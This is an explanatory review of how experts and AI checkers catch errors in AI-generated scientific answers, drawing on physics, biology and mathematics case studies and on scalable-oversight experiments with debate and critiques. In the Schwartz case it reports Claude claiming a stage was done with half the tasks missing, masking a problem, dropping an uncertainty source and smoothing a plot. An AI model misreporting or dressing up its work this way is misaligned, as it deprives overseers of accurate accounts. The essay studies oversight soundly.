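Weak checks can add up to a strong one if each has a new chance of exposing the error. For example, if a verifier catches a false claim only 20% of the time in each round, the probability that the claim survives ten rounds is at most 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

Sedoc and colleagues tested the idea on language models, for which the guarantee doesn't hold. One model broke its answer into three to five claims, and a smaller, weaker model challenged the most doubtful one. The checker then accepted the answer, rejected it or asked again. On GPQA Diamond, with GPT-5.4 answering and GPT-5.4-mini checking, 97.6% of the answers that the checker accepted without revision were correct. If all the other answers are counted as rejected, the published figures imply that the checker caught about 95% of the wrong answers but also rejected about 46% of the correct ones.

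With Claude Sonnet 4.6 answering and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 checking, the detection rate was only about 46% and the false alarm rate about 16%. A weaker checker's performance evidently depends a lot on how strict it is and what it knows. The answering model also contributed to some of the detections, because an answer counted as rejected if that model abandoned it when challenged.

For human experts, *ChemExplain* offers some indirect support. After answering each question, the chemists read the evidence from the source paper and rated whether the test's listed answer was clearly the best-supported one. Their ratings averaged 4.4 out of 5, even though they had chosen a different answer about 27% of the time. They seem to have recognised many correct explanations that they hadn't found themselves. However, they knew which answer the test counted as correct, and nobody showed them a wrong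 answer with equally convincing evidence. Some of their agreement could be the same deference that leads people to accept confident errors.

The advantage of checking over solving also varies with the question. Ten rounds of questions help only if they test different things. If a biologist doesn't know that a protein behaves differently in living cells than in a test tube, that gap will affect every question she asks about it. In *SciPredict*, experts often had nothing on the page to check, because only the experiment could show which prediction was right. An expert's approval can remain valuable as models overtake her if she can recompute, substitute or look up something in the answer. If the answer offers only a plausible account of why one cause matters more than another, her approval is worth little more than her own guess.

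## What happened when scientists relied on AI answers in real research?

In most of the experiments described so far, reviewers did not choose the questions and faced little or no consequence for missing an error. Researchers who build their own work on AI answers have more time and more reason to check them, and usually specialize in something very close to the question. Some have still missed serious errors. Published accounts of a few cases describe the AI answer, who checked it and how the error was found.

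### A physics paper built on an idea from GPT-5

Stephen Hsu, a theoretical physicist at Michigan State University, asked several AI models about a paper he had published in 2014. GPT-5 summarised it well and proposed a new line of research. Hsu published the resulting paper, *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu, 2025), in *Physics Letters B*.

In standard quantum mechanics, the rule for how a system changes (its Hamiltonian) doesn't depend on the state the system is in. In a nonlinear version, it does. GPT-5 suggested a way to test whether a nonlinear theory is compatible with relativity. Relativity has no universal "now", so physicists can slice spacetime into successive moments in many ways, and their predictions must not depend on the slicing. The test moves a slice slightly forward at two places, x and y, that are too far apart for light to pass between them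 in time, and asks whether the order matters:

[δ/δσ(x), δ/δσ(y)] |Ψ⟩ = 0

Here |Ψ⟩ is the state on the slice, δ/δσ(x) is the change when the slice moves forward at x, and the square brackets stand for the difference between the two orders. Hsu worked out what this condition requires of a nonlinear theory and concluded that such theories violate it.

The paper went through several checks. In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu describes using some copies of models to generate steps and others to verify them, with Gemini and Qwen-Max alongside GPT-5. He states in the paper that he checked all of it himself, and the journal's referees accepted it. He then announced it as possibly the first theoretical physics article whose main idea came from an AI, and OpenAI's Greg Brockman publicised it.

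Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, responded within days. In the original version of his post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), he wrote that he had no reason to think the paper was wrong, but that it was unnecessary because Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had shown in 1990 that nonlinear quantum mechanics allows signals faster than light. On 7 December he added that there was a bigger problem. Oppenheim explains in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the test detects whether a theory is local, meaning that the Hamiltonian at each point involves only quantities at that point.

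| Type of theory | Nonlinear? | Local? | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard quantum field theory | no | yes | yes |
| Linear theory with nonlocal terms | no | no | no |
| Steven Weinberg's nonlinear theory | yes | yes | yes |
| Nonlinear theory with nonlocal terms | yes | no | no |

Whether a theory passes the test depends on whether it is local, not on whether it is linear. Yet Weinberg's theory is the classic example of one that conflicts with relativity. Suppose Alice and Bob hold two particles whose spins always turn out opposite, and Bob's Hamiltonian is λ⟨Z⟩Z, where ⟨Z⟩ is the average value of his particle's spin. Before anyone measures, ⟨Z⟩ is zero, so the Hamiltonian is also zero. If Alice measures her spin as up, Bob's is down, ⟨Z⟩ becomes −1, and his Hamiltonian immediately changes to −λZ, however far away he is. The test can't detect this change because it doesn't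 include measurements on entangled particles.

Hsu noticed that Weinberg's theory passes if measurable quantities at distant points remain independent of each other. He argued that nonlinear evolution destroys this independence, so the theory fails. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, calculates that the independence survives and calls Hsu's central claim incorrect. He adds that the earlier work Hsu had co-written and cited in support concerned a nonlocal theory. Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, also suspects the step is wrong, but isn't sure whether the AI was responsible for it.

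The critics disagree on some points. Oppenheim considers Weinberg's theory incompatible with relativity and thinks the test can't detect the reason. Diósi thinks the theory gives the same results for every slicing, even though it allows signals faster than light. Kajuri thinks the test could still help rule out some nonlocal theories. On all three accounts, Hsu's general conclusion about nonlinear theories doesn't follow. *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) likewise describes the argument that nonlinear theories typically fail the test as rebutted.

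Kajuri raised a separate problem. In the late 1990s, Torre and Varadarajan showed that the method of moving arbitrary slices breaks down for quantum fields in more than two dimensions, and GPT-5 hadn't connected this result to Hsu's test. Hsu replied that the result concerns large changes of slice, while his test uses tiny ones. Kajuri asked Varadarajan, who said tiny changes are ill-defined too. Hsu then suggested that a version of the test might still work if one ignores very short distances, and Kajuri thought that plausible.

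Hsu knew the subject about as well as a reviewer can, but he also had a reason to believe the result, because it agreed with his own conclusion from 2014. Confirmation bias may have played a part, though the published accounts don't prove it. Checking the paper line by line would have found little, because most of the mathematics is correct. A better check is to apply the test to a linear theory with nonlocal terms, which also fails it. A specialist who thought of this check could probably do it quickly. Oppenheim says GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro also missed the flaw when he asked them to review the paper.

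In a comment on Oppenheim's post, Hsu suggested that the new conditions might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought, because they exclude a recent theory designed to avoid the older objections. His comment doesn't answer the point about locality, which Oppenheim may have added later. Hsu doesn't appear to have published a formal reply, and the journal doesn't appear to have issued a correction. Hsu had himself warned readers that even experts can miss an AI's mistakes, as The Decoder reported in *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*.

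### A formula copied from a different problem

Matthew Schwartz, a particle theorist at Harvard, expected errors and looked for them from the start. In the last two weeks of December 2025, he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a full calculation, giving it only written instructions. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published his account, *Vibe physics*, on its website, but Schwartz is frank about what went wrong.

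The calculation concerned the C-parameter, which describes the shape of the spray of debris when electrons and positrons collide. The standard approximations give nonsensical results at one point in its distribution, called the Sudakov shoulder, and the project was meant to correct the prediction there. Schwartz deliberately chose a problem he was confident he could solve without AI.

He caught some errors almost at once. Claude reported that it was ready for the next stage after doing only 7 of the 14 tasks in the first, and he pointed out that the other seven were missing. When he questioned an ln(3) term, Claude replied that it had masked a problem instead of solving it. He also doubted the set-up of another step and had Claude derive it from scratch. The draft had assumed that a certain kind of radiation changes C in proportion to its momentum, but the change is proportional to the square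 of one component of that momentum.

The plots were harder to judge. Schwartz had asked for a band showing the uncertainty in the prediction. Claude left out one source of uncertainty because it seemed too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. The final, correct plot looked similar to this invented one, so he couldn't have detected the problem just by knowing what a good plot should look like.

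The most serious error was in the factorization formula, which splits the prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately. Everything later in the paper depended on this formula. Claude had taken it from a different physical system without adapting it, and Schwartz didn't notice at first because it looked natural. He spent hours confirming that this was the problem, then told Claude what to recalculate in two sentences.

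Standard physics checks exposed more bugs. For example, a prediction shouldn't depend on an arbitrary scale introduced for convenience, and it should agree with simpler calculations where those are valid. Claude could run each check in about five minutes, but Schwartz had to say which ones to run. He also had GPT and Gemini check the detailed calculations, and still found terms that all three models had missed.

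Schwartz spent about a week of a two-week project getting the results right. He estimates that he would have needed three to five months without AI, so by that estimate he saved months even with this much checking. He also judged for himself that the final paper is correct, so he may have missed errors.

### Checking reports from an AI research system

Each physics case relies on one person's account of a single project. The evidence on Kosmos, an AI system that analyses data and searches the literature for up to 12 hours and then writes reports, also includes ratings of a sample of its statements. In *Kosmos* (2025), the system's developers at Edison Scientific and their collaborators (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues) took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to mark each as supported or refuted. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

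| Basis of the statement | Statements | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 (85.5%) |
| Scientific literature | 28 | 23 (82.1%) |
| Interpretation combining the two | 19 | 11 (57.9%) |
| All | 102 | 81 (79.4%) |

Interpretations made up 19% of the statements but 38% of those the scientists refuted. There were only 19 interpretations, so the true share of sound ones could easily be 20 percentage points above or below the observed share. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically important, and the evaluators found many of its claims too strong.

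In one study, chilled mouse brains contained more of certain nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Kosmos correctly identified this pattern and attributed it to recycling of old material. It ruled out the alternative, that the cells were making more nucleotides from scratch, because the amounts of raw material and product were not strongly related. But the data recorded only how much of each substance was present at one moment, not how fast cells were making it, so even a correct calculation could not support that conclusion.

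The scientists who checked the statements did not see Kosmos's code or the papers it cited, so they had to repeat the analysis or search the literature themselves. The exercise therefore doesn't show how many errors they would have noticed by reading the reports, but it probably gives a better idea of how many there were. However, a refuted statement wasn't always wrong, since two competent analysts can make different choices and get different results. Some evaluators first answered "unsure", so the team clarified any unclear statements and asked them for a definite verdict.

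Checking a whole report this way is slow. According to Mitchener and colleagues, each discovery in a report contains about 25 claims based on eight or nine separate analyses or literature searches. If a fifth of the claims are wrong, each discovery contains about five errors. The team assumes elsewhere that an expert needs two hours for one data analysis. At that rate, repeating eight or nine would take up to 18 hours per discovery, and a report usually presents three or four discoveries.

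In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), two researchers outside the company, tested three Kosmos hypotheses in radiation biology. They compared each proposed relationship with what randomly chosen genes would show in the same data.

Kosmos had generated the hypothesis that cells with more active DNA repair genes respond more strongly to radiation through p53, a protein that switches on other genes when DNA is damaged. The idea fits known biology. In the data, the correlation was weak and negative (−0.40), and 76% of random sets of five genes gave a correlation at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis false, but they had only four cell lines, and with so few, even a perfect ranking in either direction would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The data could neither establish the relationship nor rule it out, and a biologist could have seen this from the sample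 size alone.

The one clear success concerns a gene called CDO1. Across 16 breast cancer cell lines, its activity before irradiation correlated at 0.70 with how strongly a group of genes responded, and only 0.39% of random genes did as well. This is weaker evidence if Kosmos found the gene by searching the same data. About 39 of every 10,000 genes would do at least as well, so we would expect a search for strong correlations to find one. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they used the same datasets as Kosmos. A second gene from the same hypothesis, OGT, did no better than many random genes. Nusrat and Nusrat classed a 12-gene signature for predicting the return of prostate cancer as uncertain. It ranked patients better than most random signatures did, but the difference in risk it found was not unusually large.

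### A proof that lasted less than a week

In mathematics, experts caught an error much faster, in a setting designed to reveal it. For *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions that they had solved in their own research, but kept the solutions secret. They released the solutions on 13 February 2026, and OpenAI posted an unreleased model's attempts at all ten just after midnight Pacific time that night.

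In a post quoted by The Sociable, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six of the attempts had a high chance of being correct, based on feedback from experts. One of the six was for problem 2, from representation theory, which asks whether a single function can work for every member of an infinite family. According to *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI believed by 20 February that this proof was wrong, after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

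Scientific American reported that experts had also begun to question other groups' plausible solutions almost as soon as the official ones came out. These experts had advantages Hsu's referees lacked. The people who set the questions already had proofs, and everyone knew the attempts came from machines and might be wrong. Mathematicians can also usually agree on whether a step in a proof is valid, whereas Oppenheim and Diósi still disagree about what the test in Hsu's paper should detect.

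Organised checking took considerable effort. In a second round, four AI systems produced 39 submissions, and at least two specialists reported on each, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). The organisers paid the graders and brought them to Harvard for two days of intensive review. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called grading AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American. For the third round, in October 2026, a blank answer scored zero and a wrong proof could score below zero, so the results reflected the burden on the reader.

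### The errors nobody reports

Oppenheim examined Hsu's paper because Hsu had openly credited GPT-5 and OpenAI had promoted the result. If Hsu had presented the idea as his own, perhaps nobody would have looked closely at a short paper on a specialised topic. Researchers can't study cases in which scientists conceal their use of AI or never learn that an answer was wrong.

Errors can also stay hidden in work that many people read. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking tool called OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven mathematics preprints that OpenAI had released. OpenAI's reviewers had missed the mistakes, and outside experts confirmed them, although the main conclusions survived. The paper cites the tool's own list of case studies, so an independent account would be more convincing. If the list is accurate, someone counting known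 errors in those preprints before the tool was used might have found none.

Routine errors that experts catch go unreported for a different reason. A chemist who notices an impossible structure in an answer and asks again has nothing worth publishing. Schwartz's account is unusual because it includes many small errors he caught.

Together, these two gaps make it impossible to estimate a detection rate by counting published cases. Suppose scientists encounter 10,000 serious errors in AI answers, catch 9,000 and miss 1,000. They write about 9 of the catches, and other people discover and publicise 50 of the misses. Misses then make up 85% of the 59 public cases, although the scientists missed only 10% of the errors. The same 59 cases could come from scientists who caught 1,000 errors and missed 9,000, if nearly all of the misses stayed hidden.

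Samples chosen before anyone knows the outcome avoid much of this problem. OpenAI's attempts at all ten First Proof questions are public, including the failures. The Kosmos statements also came from a sample, but Kosmos's developers chose the three reports and describe them only as representative.

Hsu's paper passed a specialist's own check, review by several models and a journal's referees, so those three safeguards together don't guarantee that a paper's central argument is sound. But a single paper that became famous for its origin can't show how often they fail.

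The cases also suggest where to look for errors. GPT-5's test was a valid calculation that measured the wrong property, Claude's formula belonged to a different physical system, and Kosmos drew a conclusion about rates from data that contained no rates. A reader could have followed the steps in each case without finding the error, because they started from the wrong test or formula or didn't support the conclusion. Errors of this kind may be overrepresented among published cases, since a scientist who finds a wrong sign usually just corrects it. But in the Kosmos sample, which nobody selected for its errors, interpretations were also wrong more often than the analyses behind them.

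## Which aids and procedures help experts catch more errors?

Schwartz caught many of Claude's errors because he knew which checks to ask for, while Hsu's paper passed several checks that weren't aimed at its central mistake. Researchers have run experiments comparing some ways of checking, such as questioning the model, searching the web, hearing arguments for both answers or reading a critique. Most of the participants were not experts in what they judged, so the results apply best to scientists judging answers beyond their own knowledge. Working out the answer first and adding a second reviewer who works independently both seem promising for ordinary expert review, but they have had much less direct testing.

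### Judging a model that knows more than you do

Scalable oversight is research on how people can judge the work of AI systems that know more than they do. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe the usual experiment, which they call sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people:

1. Researchers choose a task on which the model does better than most people but worse than specialists.
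2. People without the specialist knowledge use the model to reach answers they trust. They can't ask specialists or consult what specialists have written.
3. Specialists, or an answer key, then show how often these people were right.

The people in step 2 stand in for future experts who have to judge a model that knows more than they do. Some experts are already in that position. The organic chemist who answered the *ChemExplain* questions scored half as much as GPT-5.4 on those outside his own area.

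Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version with ten people from a data-labelling company. Five answered exam questions from many subjects. The other five answered questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes for each question. All ten could chat with an Anthropic model and learned the right answer after each question. The results exclude one person from each group who, when working without help, did far better than the others.

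| Share of correct answers | Examination questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with its best method | 66% | 67% |
| People using the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone, which suggests that they noticed some of its errors. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations for their work on confirmation bias and found that, on the examination questions, participants were more often right after short conversations and most often right when they hadn't consulted the model at all. They may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answer to the rest, which would explain their better results on these questions even if they hadn't noticed any errors.

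A rough calculation supports this. With four options per question, someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest would score about 57%, which is what these participants scored alone. The model also scored 57% when asked directly. If participants used their own answers where they knew them and the model's elsewhere, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or about 75%, which is what they scored. They could therefore have got the whole improvement without catching any errors on questions they couldn't answer themselves. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy would add only about two points to the model's own score.

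The conversations don't prove that participants did this, because participants may have asked more about harder questions. For the stories, Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy. Some participants asked the model to quote the passage that contained the answer, then looked for the quotation in the story. A scientist can likewise ask for the exact sentence in a paper that supports a claim, then look for it in the paper.

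Recchia and colleagues also ran an experiment with questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know. They recruited 192 non-experts online and gave each of them four two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5 had answered three of each person's four questions correctly beforehand. Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model, compared with 75% for the model alone.

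The published figures imply that participants rejected 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers, a detection rate of 38%, and about 18% of its 576 correct answers. They did worse than the model because they replaced about 100 correct answers with wrong ones and corrected only 72 wrong ones. The 38% overstates how well they detected errors, since in 20 of the 72 cases the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation.

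### Searching for confirmation

Participants in that experiment couldn't look anything up. For their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers, who answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban over several weeks. A few had worked or trained in medicine or law, but most had no relevant expertise.

Participants first estimated the probability that each option was right. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a second estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a third. GPT-4 was wrong on 12 of the 48 questions.

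On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increased confidence to confirmation bias and say that participants may have become surer of the answer's conclusion whenever they found support for one of its claims. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, which a search will confirm.

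Becoming somewhat more confident after a search that finds no contradiction can be reasonable. Suppose 75% of answers are right, and a search exposes 30% of the wrong ones and never casts doubt on a right one. After a search that finds nothing wrong, the probability that the answer is right is

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.70) ≈ 81%

But average confidence in the wrong answers should still fall from 75% to about 57% (0.70 × 81%), because confidence drops to zero for the 30% that the search exposes. The freelancers' average rose instead, so they probably gave supporting evidence too much weight. With only 12 wrong answers, though, a few unusually misleading questions could have contributed.

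Half of the freelancers also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research. The questions did not significantly change accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Specialists who read the guidance for the 12 wrong answers thought only 39% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Better questions might have helped the freelancers, and an expert would presumably know better which claim to look up.

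Another ten people did the same research without AI and also averaged 73%. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two scored lower than nearly all 106. The group was small and not randomly assigned, but its results show no sign that reading GPT-4's answer improved on 20 minutes of searching.

### Hearing the case for both answers

A reader who sees only the model's argument for its answer may not think of the objection that would refute it. In the experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues therefore showed half of the participants an argument for each option before they talked to the model. This group was right 73% of the time and the other group 69%, a difference that wasn't significant in the planned analysis. The group that saw both arguments did better on questions the model had got wrong, but this comparison was unplanned and needs repeating.

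In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers and respond to each other, and a person decides which is right. Supporters hope that a false claim will be harder to defend when an equally capable opponent is looking for its weaknesses. Researchers often compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one of the two answers, chosen at random, so the adviser is wrong about half the time.

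Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025) recruited 68 members of the public, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptical of them. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, with help from either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser.

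In 140 sessions, the single adviser argued against a participant's correct answer, and it persuaded the participant to give up that answer about half the time. When the adviser was right and the participant was wrong, the participant switched 75% of the time, so the adviser was somewhat more persuasive when it was right.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 helped people judge claims about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The 507 participants, spread over five experiments, were not experts in these subjects. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and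 48.8% after).

The result supports debate less strongly than the 16-point rise suggests. The debate group started ten points behind the other group and finished only nine points ahead. The percentages are consistent with about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the other, which would give a margin of error of about 15 points on that nine-point difference. The debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% is not far above guessing.

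The larger problem is with the comparison, because a real model is right much more often than half the time and usually argues for the answer it rates most likely to be correct. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which people judging a leading model did better with debate, or any similar procedure, than with only the model's argument for its own answer.

The COVID-19 results allow an estimate of how debate would do against a more realistic adviser. The first two rows below come from the published counts and percentages. The debate row assumes that people judge debates equally well whether the model's own answer is right or wrong.

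| What people used | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Surviving error share if 20% of answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-3.5 (Recchia and colleagues) | 38% | 18% | 16% |
| Single adviser (Rahman and colleagues) | 37% | 16% | 16% |
| Debate (Rahman and colleagues) | 70% | 30% | 10% |

On these figures, people catch nearly twice as many errors with debate as with a single adviser, but they also reject nearly twice as many correct answers. They would make the right decision about 70% of the time with debate and 75% with the adviser, compared with 80% if they accepted every answer. Debate would still leave fewer errors among the answers they approved. It could therefore suit a chemist who is choosing which of many proposed reactions to try and can do without some of the good ones, but not someone who needs the best available answer to a single question.

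The assumption behind the debate row is probably optimistic. When a model gets a question wrong, the copy of it assigned to defend the true answer may not produce the best argument for that answer. Rahman and colleagues gave their debaters relevant scientific sources, which would help, but nobody has such sources for a question at the edge of research.

### Critiques written by a model

A critique takes fewer resources than a debate. One model writes the answer, another lists possible faults, and the expert decides which faults are real. The expert then has to check specific objections instead of finding the errors alone. A physicist who might overlook a misapplied formula can usually tell whether the formula applies once a critique flags it.

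Early work mostly concerned summaries and computer code. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries (reported in Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*). Larger models wrote better critiques, but their answers were also harder to criticise. Better critiques may therefore only offset the growing difficulty of finding errors.

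McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained models to criticise code written by other models. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), the critics caught more bugs than people working without help, and evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the code contained a model's own errors. The critics found mistakes in training data that reviewers had rated flawless. They also reported bugs that didn't exist, though people working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic alone.

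False objections matter more as answers improve. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 30% of correct ones. If 5% of 1,000 answers are wrong, it raises 40 justified objections and 285 unjustified ones. An expert who investigates them all will spend most of her time on correct answers, and may start to dismiss objections without checking. A critic that objects to every answer doesn't help her decide which ones to check.

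A critique can also replace the expert's own check. Elasky and colleagues saw something like this in an experiment where weaker models, rather than people, judged stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems. In three of five pairs of models, a critic made the judge 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept wrong solutions, without making it reject many more correct ones. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The judges in these pairs relied on the critic's view, checked the solutions much less often and did no better than without a critic.

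In the same experiment, further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate. If this also holds for people, a scientist could get most of that benefit by asking a second model for its strongest objection to an answer, then checking the objection herself.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system found 71 errors and the worst 30. The best system's rate is much higher than the 29% of major errors that BMJ reviewers found, but the papers and errors were different. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a system could have scored well by objecting to almost everything. The study also didn't test whether human experts catch more errors when they use the AI reports.

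### Working out the answer first

If experts decide on an answer before reading the model's, the model can't have influenced that answer. Participants in the experiment by Bowman and colleagues found a milder version of this useful, asking the model for definitions and individual facts before asking for the answer. One of them explained that this avoided being "primed into believing false answers". *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites research in which "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they rely on an AI, reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did.

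People who write down a first answer can still be misled by a model if that answer is a guess. Everyone in both experiments by Recchia and colleagues recorded an initial estimate, but many moved towards the model's wrong answers. The dermatology physicians had more knowledge to rely on and kept about two thirds of their correct answers when the system gave a different one. None of these experiments compared people who answered first with people who didn't, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

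Answering first may also make experts less willing to learn from a correct AI. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and could then revise their own ratings. They caught 44% of the planted errors, with a false alarm rate of 10%. They revised only 21% of their ratings after seeing planted errors and 17% after seeing correct assessments, so the AI had little influence on them whether it was right or wrong.

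A stricter procedure is to complete the two answers separately and accept them only if they agree. Freelancers who researched the questions without AI were right 73% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 0.73 × 0.75, or 55%, of the questions, and both wrong on 0.27 × 0.25, or 7%. Where they agreed, they would be wrong about 11% of the time, compared with 25% for GPT-4 alone. They would disagree on the remaining 38% of the questions, which would need further checking.

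This only works if the expert's answer is independent of the model's sources as well as its text. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) gives an example involving tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that can get trapped in defects in a material. An AI agent wrote a simulation based on a published paper that had left out a term for tritium that escapes when heat repairs the defects. The agent copied the omission, so the simulation overestimated the trapped tritium.

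Comparing the code with the paper line by line would not have revealed the error, because the two matched perfectly. The team found it only through extensive testing and a review in which people looked for faults. A physicist who wrote down from scratch how tritium enters and leaves the defects would have had a good chance of noticing the missing term.

Scientists often ask a model a question to avoid doing a full derivation, but a partial one can still help. Before reading the answer, a scientist can take a few minutes to write down its expected sign, units and rough size, and what should happen in a simple limiting case. This gives her a check that the model's explanation can't influence, though it won't expose an error that leaves all of these features correct.

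### Breaking the review into small checks

An expert who can't derive an answer may still be able to test parts of it. Zhang and colleagues work out mathematically when many small checks are better than one large one. They extend the idea of interactive proofs to reviewers who sometimes make mistakes, but they haven't tested it on people.

One of their examples is checking a matrix product, a common step in scientific calculations. Suppose a model claims that multiplying the matrices A and B gives C. Instead of repeating the whole multiplication, a reviewer can choose a random column x of zeros and ones and check whether

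A(Bx) = Cx

This takes far less arithmetic. A wrong C passes the check at most half the time, whichever entries are wrong. The probability that it passes five checks, each with a fresh random column, is at most 1/32, or about 3%.

The reviewer's own slips limit how many checks are useful. If she carries out each check correctly 95% of the time, and any slip makes a correct answer fail, a correct answer has a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of passing five checks and a 60% chance of passing ten. Repeating a failed check before rejecting the answer would prevent many of these mistaken rejections.

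Random selection prevents the model from steering the reviewer towards the parts that are right. A scientist loses this protection if she checks only the steps that the model explains most fully or that she finds most interesting. She can instead simply check five citations or five intermediate results chosen at random, although this will often miss an error that affects only one citation or result.

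Many scientific arguments don't divide so neatly. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges identified some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Small checks would also have missed the flaw in Hsu's paper, so someone still has to check whether the steps together answer the question.

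### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and work independently. Each misses 40%, so both miss 0.40 × 0.40, or 16%, and together they catch 84%. This assumes that an error missed by the first reviewer is no harder than average for the second. In practice, experts often miss the same errors.

To see how much this matters, suppose that a quarter of all errors are invisible to everyone with the same training, and that each reviewer catches 80% of the rest. Each still catches 0.75 × 0.80, or 60%, overall. But the share that both miss is

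0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20² = 28%

| Reviewers | Errors all of them miss, if independent | Errors all of them miss, if a quarter are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 28% |
| 3 | 6% | 26% |
| 5 | 1% | 25% |

A third reviewer adds very little when reviewers share blind spots. AI reviewers have blind spots too. When Litvak pooled the reports of all the systems, they covered 93 of the 100 planted errors. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, meaning information Litvak had deleted from a paper. Human experts can share habits as well as gaps in knowledge. For example, most of the Langley researchers had the same habit with citations.

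A second reviewer also brings more false alarms if one objection is enough to reject an answer. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of correct answers, the pair rejects 19%. When 20% of all answers are wrong, the share of accepted answers that are wrong falls from 10% with one reviewer to about 5% with two independent reviewers, but only to about 8% if both are unable to detect the same quarter of the errors. If both reviewers must object to reject an answer, two independent reviewers reject only 1% of correct answers, but they catch only 36% of the errors, and 14% of the answers they accept are wrong, compared with 10% for one reviewer.

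Reviewers should give their verdicts before they talk to each other. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, combining independent votes after a debate raised accuracy from 43% to 63%. In a separate experiment, groups discussed their answers after the debate, and accuracy barely changed (63% before the discussion and 62% after). The voting groups were put together afterwards from individual answers and none of the participants were experts, so this isn't a direct test of two specialists. But a reviewer who knows that a respected colleague has approved an answer can easily read it less critically. Once both verdicts are on record, the reviewers can discuss whether an objection is sound, which may lead them to accept some correct answers they had rejected.

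The best second reviewer is often someone who would check the answer differently. If an answer about protein folding relies on an unfamiliar statistical method, a biologist and a statistician will probably catch more errors together than two biologists would, even if the statistician alone would catch fewer than either biologist. When only biologists are available, one can derive the main result without seeing the answer while the other checks the sources and looks for missing conditions.
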